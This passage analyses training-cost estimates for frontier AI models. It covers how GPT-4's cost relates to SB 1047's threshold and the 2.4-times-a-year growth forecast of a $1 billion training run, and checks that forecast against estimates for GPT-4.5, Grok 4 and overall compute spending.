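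GPT-4 would have fallen outside the bill whatever its cost, because its training took only about a fifth of the required operations. But the bill's wording on cost left some room for interpretation. Developers had to make a reasonable assessment of the average price, but the bill did not specify the length of contract. GPT-4's final run costs $78 million at Azure's three-year rate, which is below the threshold, and $194 million at the on-demand rate, which is above it.

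The cost condition was a late addition. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that an earlier version covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, as well as any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. He considered the change a severe weakening. Its effect would have grown as computing became cheaper. On H100s at 34% utilization and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $165 million, so if rents fell by 40%, a developer could use that much compute to train a model that the bill would not cover.

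## Using a GPT-4 figure in a cost forecast

People often forecast what later models will cost by multiplying a cost figure for GPT-4 by a yearly growth rate. The best-known forecast of this kind, by Cottier and colleagues, puts the cost of the most expensive training run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. As of December 2026, that date is less than a month away, so readers can compare the forecast with estimates for the models that came after GPT-4.

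### Fitting the growth rate

Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. They then fitted a log-linear regression to the costs, which means finding the straight line that best fits the logarithm of cost against release date. A straight line on that scale means that costs multiply by the same factor every year. Their line rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so costs grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year and doubled about every nine months.

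They repeated the exercise for other kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | Estimates | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Amortized, without TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud price | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Acquisition | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 |

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual cost estimates behind it, because an error that doubled every estimate would leave the rate unchanged. That is why estimates based on cloud prices give nearly the same growth rate as amortized costs, despite being about twice as high. The rate also changed little when Cottier and colleagues used the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, or assumed that hardware lost value faster or slower.

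An error that grows over time changes the estimated growth rate, and the TPU estimates may contain one. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of every TPU generation from 2015 to 2021 at a little over $5,000, while the launch price of Nvidia's chips rose from $5,000 for the K80 in 2014 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. This makes Google's later models look cheap next to OpenAI's and lowers the estimated growth rate. If TPUs are that cheap for Google, 2.4 is a fair figure for the industry, and 3.0 is more accurate for companies that buy from Nvidia. If the estimates for later TPUs are too low, 2.4 is too low for everyone.

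The published figures also differ slightly between versions of the research, though both give a central growth estimate of 2.4. The summary that Cottier and colleagues published in June 2024 covers 45 models and gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, along with a growth estimate of 2.6 based on cloud prices. The revised paper covers 41 models and gives a 90% interval.

The interval describes the slope of the line, but individual models can be far from the line. Release date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. For example, Epoch AI lists Google's PaLM 2, released two months after GPT-4, at $5 million, an eighth of GPT-4's cost.

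### From $40 million to $1 billion

The forecast starts from GPT-4 instead of from the fitted line. Cottier and colleagues took the costliest model in their data and assumed that the record would grow as fast as the group:

- March 2023 to January 2027 = 3.8 years
- $40 million × 2.4^3.8 = $1.1 billion

To find the date on which the cost passes $1 billion, divide the logarithm of the required increase by the logarithm of the yearly growth. From $40 million the cost has to rise 25-fold, which takes log 25 ÷ log 2.4 = 3.7 years and gives November 2026. The same calculation with other inputs gives quite different dates:

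| Cost in March 2023 | Growth per year | Passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.0 times | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.4 times | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.9 times | March 2026 |
| $78 million | 2.4 times | February 2026 |
| $100 million | 2.4 times | October 2025 |
| $12 million | 2.4 times | April 2028 |
| $160 million | 2.4 times | April 2025 |

Varying the growth rate across its 90% interval moves the date by 20 months. The last two rows use the ends of the 90% range for the $40 million estimate, and their dates are three years apart. The starting cost is therefore the larger source of error over a period this short, and the growth rate would overtake it only after about seven years.

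The $40 million rows forecast when a developer's amortized cost will reach $1 billion, while the $78 million row forecasts when the rent for such a run will. If the amortized cost reaches $1 billion in November 2026, the rent would have passed it some months earlier, so the two dates can both be right. We can't tell which cost the $100 million row forecasts, because Altman never defined the cost he was talking about. A forecast that starts from the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's cluster passes $1 billion by June 2023, but that date is for the price of a cluster, not for a training run that uses up $1 billion of hardware.

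### GPT-4.5 and the error of mixing costs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cost of renting the cluster for its final training run from three inputs, each with a low value (10th percentile) and a high value (90th percentile). The estimate of the cluster's size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the low and high values, which is the same ratio above the low value as it is below the high one.

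| Input | Low | High | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Multiplying the middle values gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the three errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the cost was between roughly $200 million and $750 million. A cost above $1 billion would require all three inputs to be near the top of their ranges.

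This $390 million for GPT-4.5 is a rental cost, so the comparable GPT-4 figure is the $78 million rental estimate. Between the two, costs rose fivefold in just under two years, or 2.3 times a year. Using the $40 million estimate for GPT-4, which is an amortized cost, gives a tenfold increase, or 3.2 times a year, but most of the apparent acceleration comes from switching between two kinds of cost.

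Using one kind of cost also gives a fair early test of the trend. Starting from GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million, growth of 2.5 times a year would give $470 million by February 2025. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is slightly lower, well within the margin of error.

### The costliest models since GPT-4

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the most expensive model in Epoch AI's cost table, at $500 million. The table's previous record was $50 million, for Llama 3.1-405B.

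In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put Grok 4 at $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours. It calculated the cost from rental prices of about $2 an hour, then from depreciation and electricity, and got the same total. Electricity accounted for only $40 million of that, for 310 million kilowatt-hours at around 13 cents each. The weak point is the number of chip-hours, which Epoch derived from details about the earlier Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up its training. Epoch describes xAI's public statements as often vague.

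Whether Grok 4 is above or below the trend depends on the kind of cost:

| Kind of cost | GPT-4 | Trend by July 2025 | Grok 4 estimate | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | $40 million | $300 million | $490 million | 2.9 times |
| Cloud price | $78 million | $650 million | $490 million | 2.2 times |

The $1 billion forecast uses amortized cost, and by that measure Grok 4 was ahead of schedule. If the record training cost grew 2.4 times a year from there, it would pass $1 billion in the spring of 2026. But the rental and ownership estimates differ by a factor of two for GPT-4 and are the same for Grok 4. Some of that change may come from Epoch's method, which spread Grok 4's hardware cost over an estimated useful life, a slightly different formula from the one Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4.

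Newer estimates of the growth rate are higher too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Two other figures on the dashboard imply roughly the same rate. Training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4. From $40 million in March 2023, growth of 3.5-fold a year would have taken the cost past $700 million by the release of Grok 4 and past $1 billion in October 2025. The estimate for Grok 4 falls between this trend and the slower one.

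No model in Epoch's cost table has reached $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch's database month by month and, as of July 2026, shows roughly a tenfold increase since GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced about an 18-fold increase. The difference isn't independent evidence that costs have grown more slowly than that, because the chart is flat after July 2025 only for lack of a higher published estimate from Epoch since Grok 4.

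Record training costs also tend to rise in jumps, so a single date is a poor test of a forecast. In December 2019 OpenAI published OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and cost $4 million to train by Epoch AI's estimate. No later model in the table cost more until GPT-3.5, at $5 million, almost three years later. A forecast that started from OpenAI Five and grew by 2.4 times a year would have been too high by a factor of ten in November 2022. Four months later, when GPT-4 came out, it would have been too high by less than a factor of two.

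### Amodei's prediction

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expected the $1 billion run much sooner. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that existing models cost about $100 million to train, "plus or minus factor two or three", and that models then in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion". He expected costs of up to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to The Decoder's report of the interview. In a 2023 interview with the venture-capital firm a16z, he had predicted models costing around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025.

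Amodei didn't define cost either, and a chief executive may well think in terms of budgets instead of depreciation. GPT-4.5 is the best available check on his remark to Klein, since Epoch AI thinks its training began in May 2024 and it came out early the next year, as he said such models would. At $390 million, it cost about four times as much as his $100 million models, while $1 billion is about two and a half times its cost. By ratio it is therefore closer to $1 billion, though a listener in 2024 would probably have expected a higher figure. His $10 billion runs have no public support, since the highest published estimate is a twentieth of that.

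A leading model could still be fairly cheap to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to company comments that Epoch AI collected. Epoch had so little other information that it reversed the usual calculation and estimated the training compute from the cost, which gave a ninefold range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

### Less disclosure

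That reversal reflects a larger problem with testing the forecast. Counting chip-hours requires details of either the model or the cluster. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameters, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. OpenAI withheld much the same information about GPT-4, but a detailed leak supplied it. Published estimates have become scarcer too, as the research chapter of the 2026 AI Index lists no section on training costs.

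The missing models are mostly the newest ones, and probably include the most expensive. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, then 14 months old, as the largest known. If compute had kept growing 5 times a year, the largest run by then would have been about seven times as large. Either growth slowed sharply or, more likely, developers completed larger runs that Epoch couldn't measure. The lack of a known $1 billion run is therefore weak evidence against the forecast.

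### Spending outside the final run

Even a complete list of final training runs would cover only a small part of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and got a total of $5 billion for research and training. Assuming three years would have raised that total to $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter, though Epoch found the totals broadly consistent with OpenAI's revenue and reported losses.

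About $500 million of the $5 billion, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu compared this share with the shares at two Chinese companies. GPT-4.5 alone accounts for nearly four-fifths of the $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, generating synthetic training data, models OpenAI had not released, and other research.

Spending on a model's final training run can fall while the total cost of developing it rises. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. GPT-5's total cost may therefore have been higher than GPT-4.5's, and Epoch thinks it probably took more compute once experiments are included.

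Total spending has also grown faster than 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure the cost of a model, but they do show what developers can afford.

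OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A $1 billion final training run would take up 2% of that, whereas GPT-4.5 took up about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The money for such a run was clearly available by the forecast date, and a developer may already have completed one without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate its cost.
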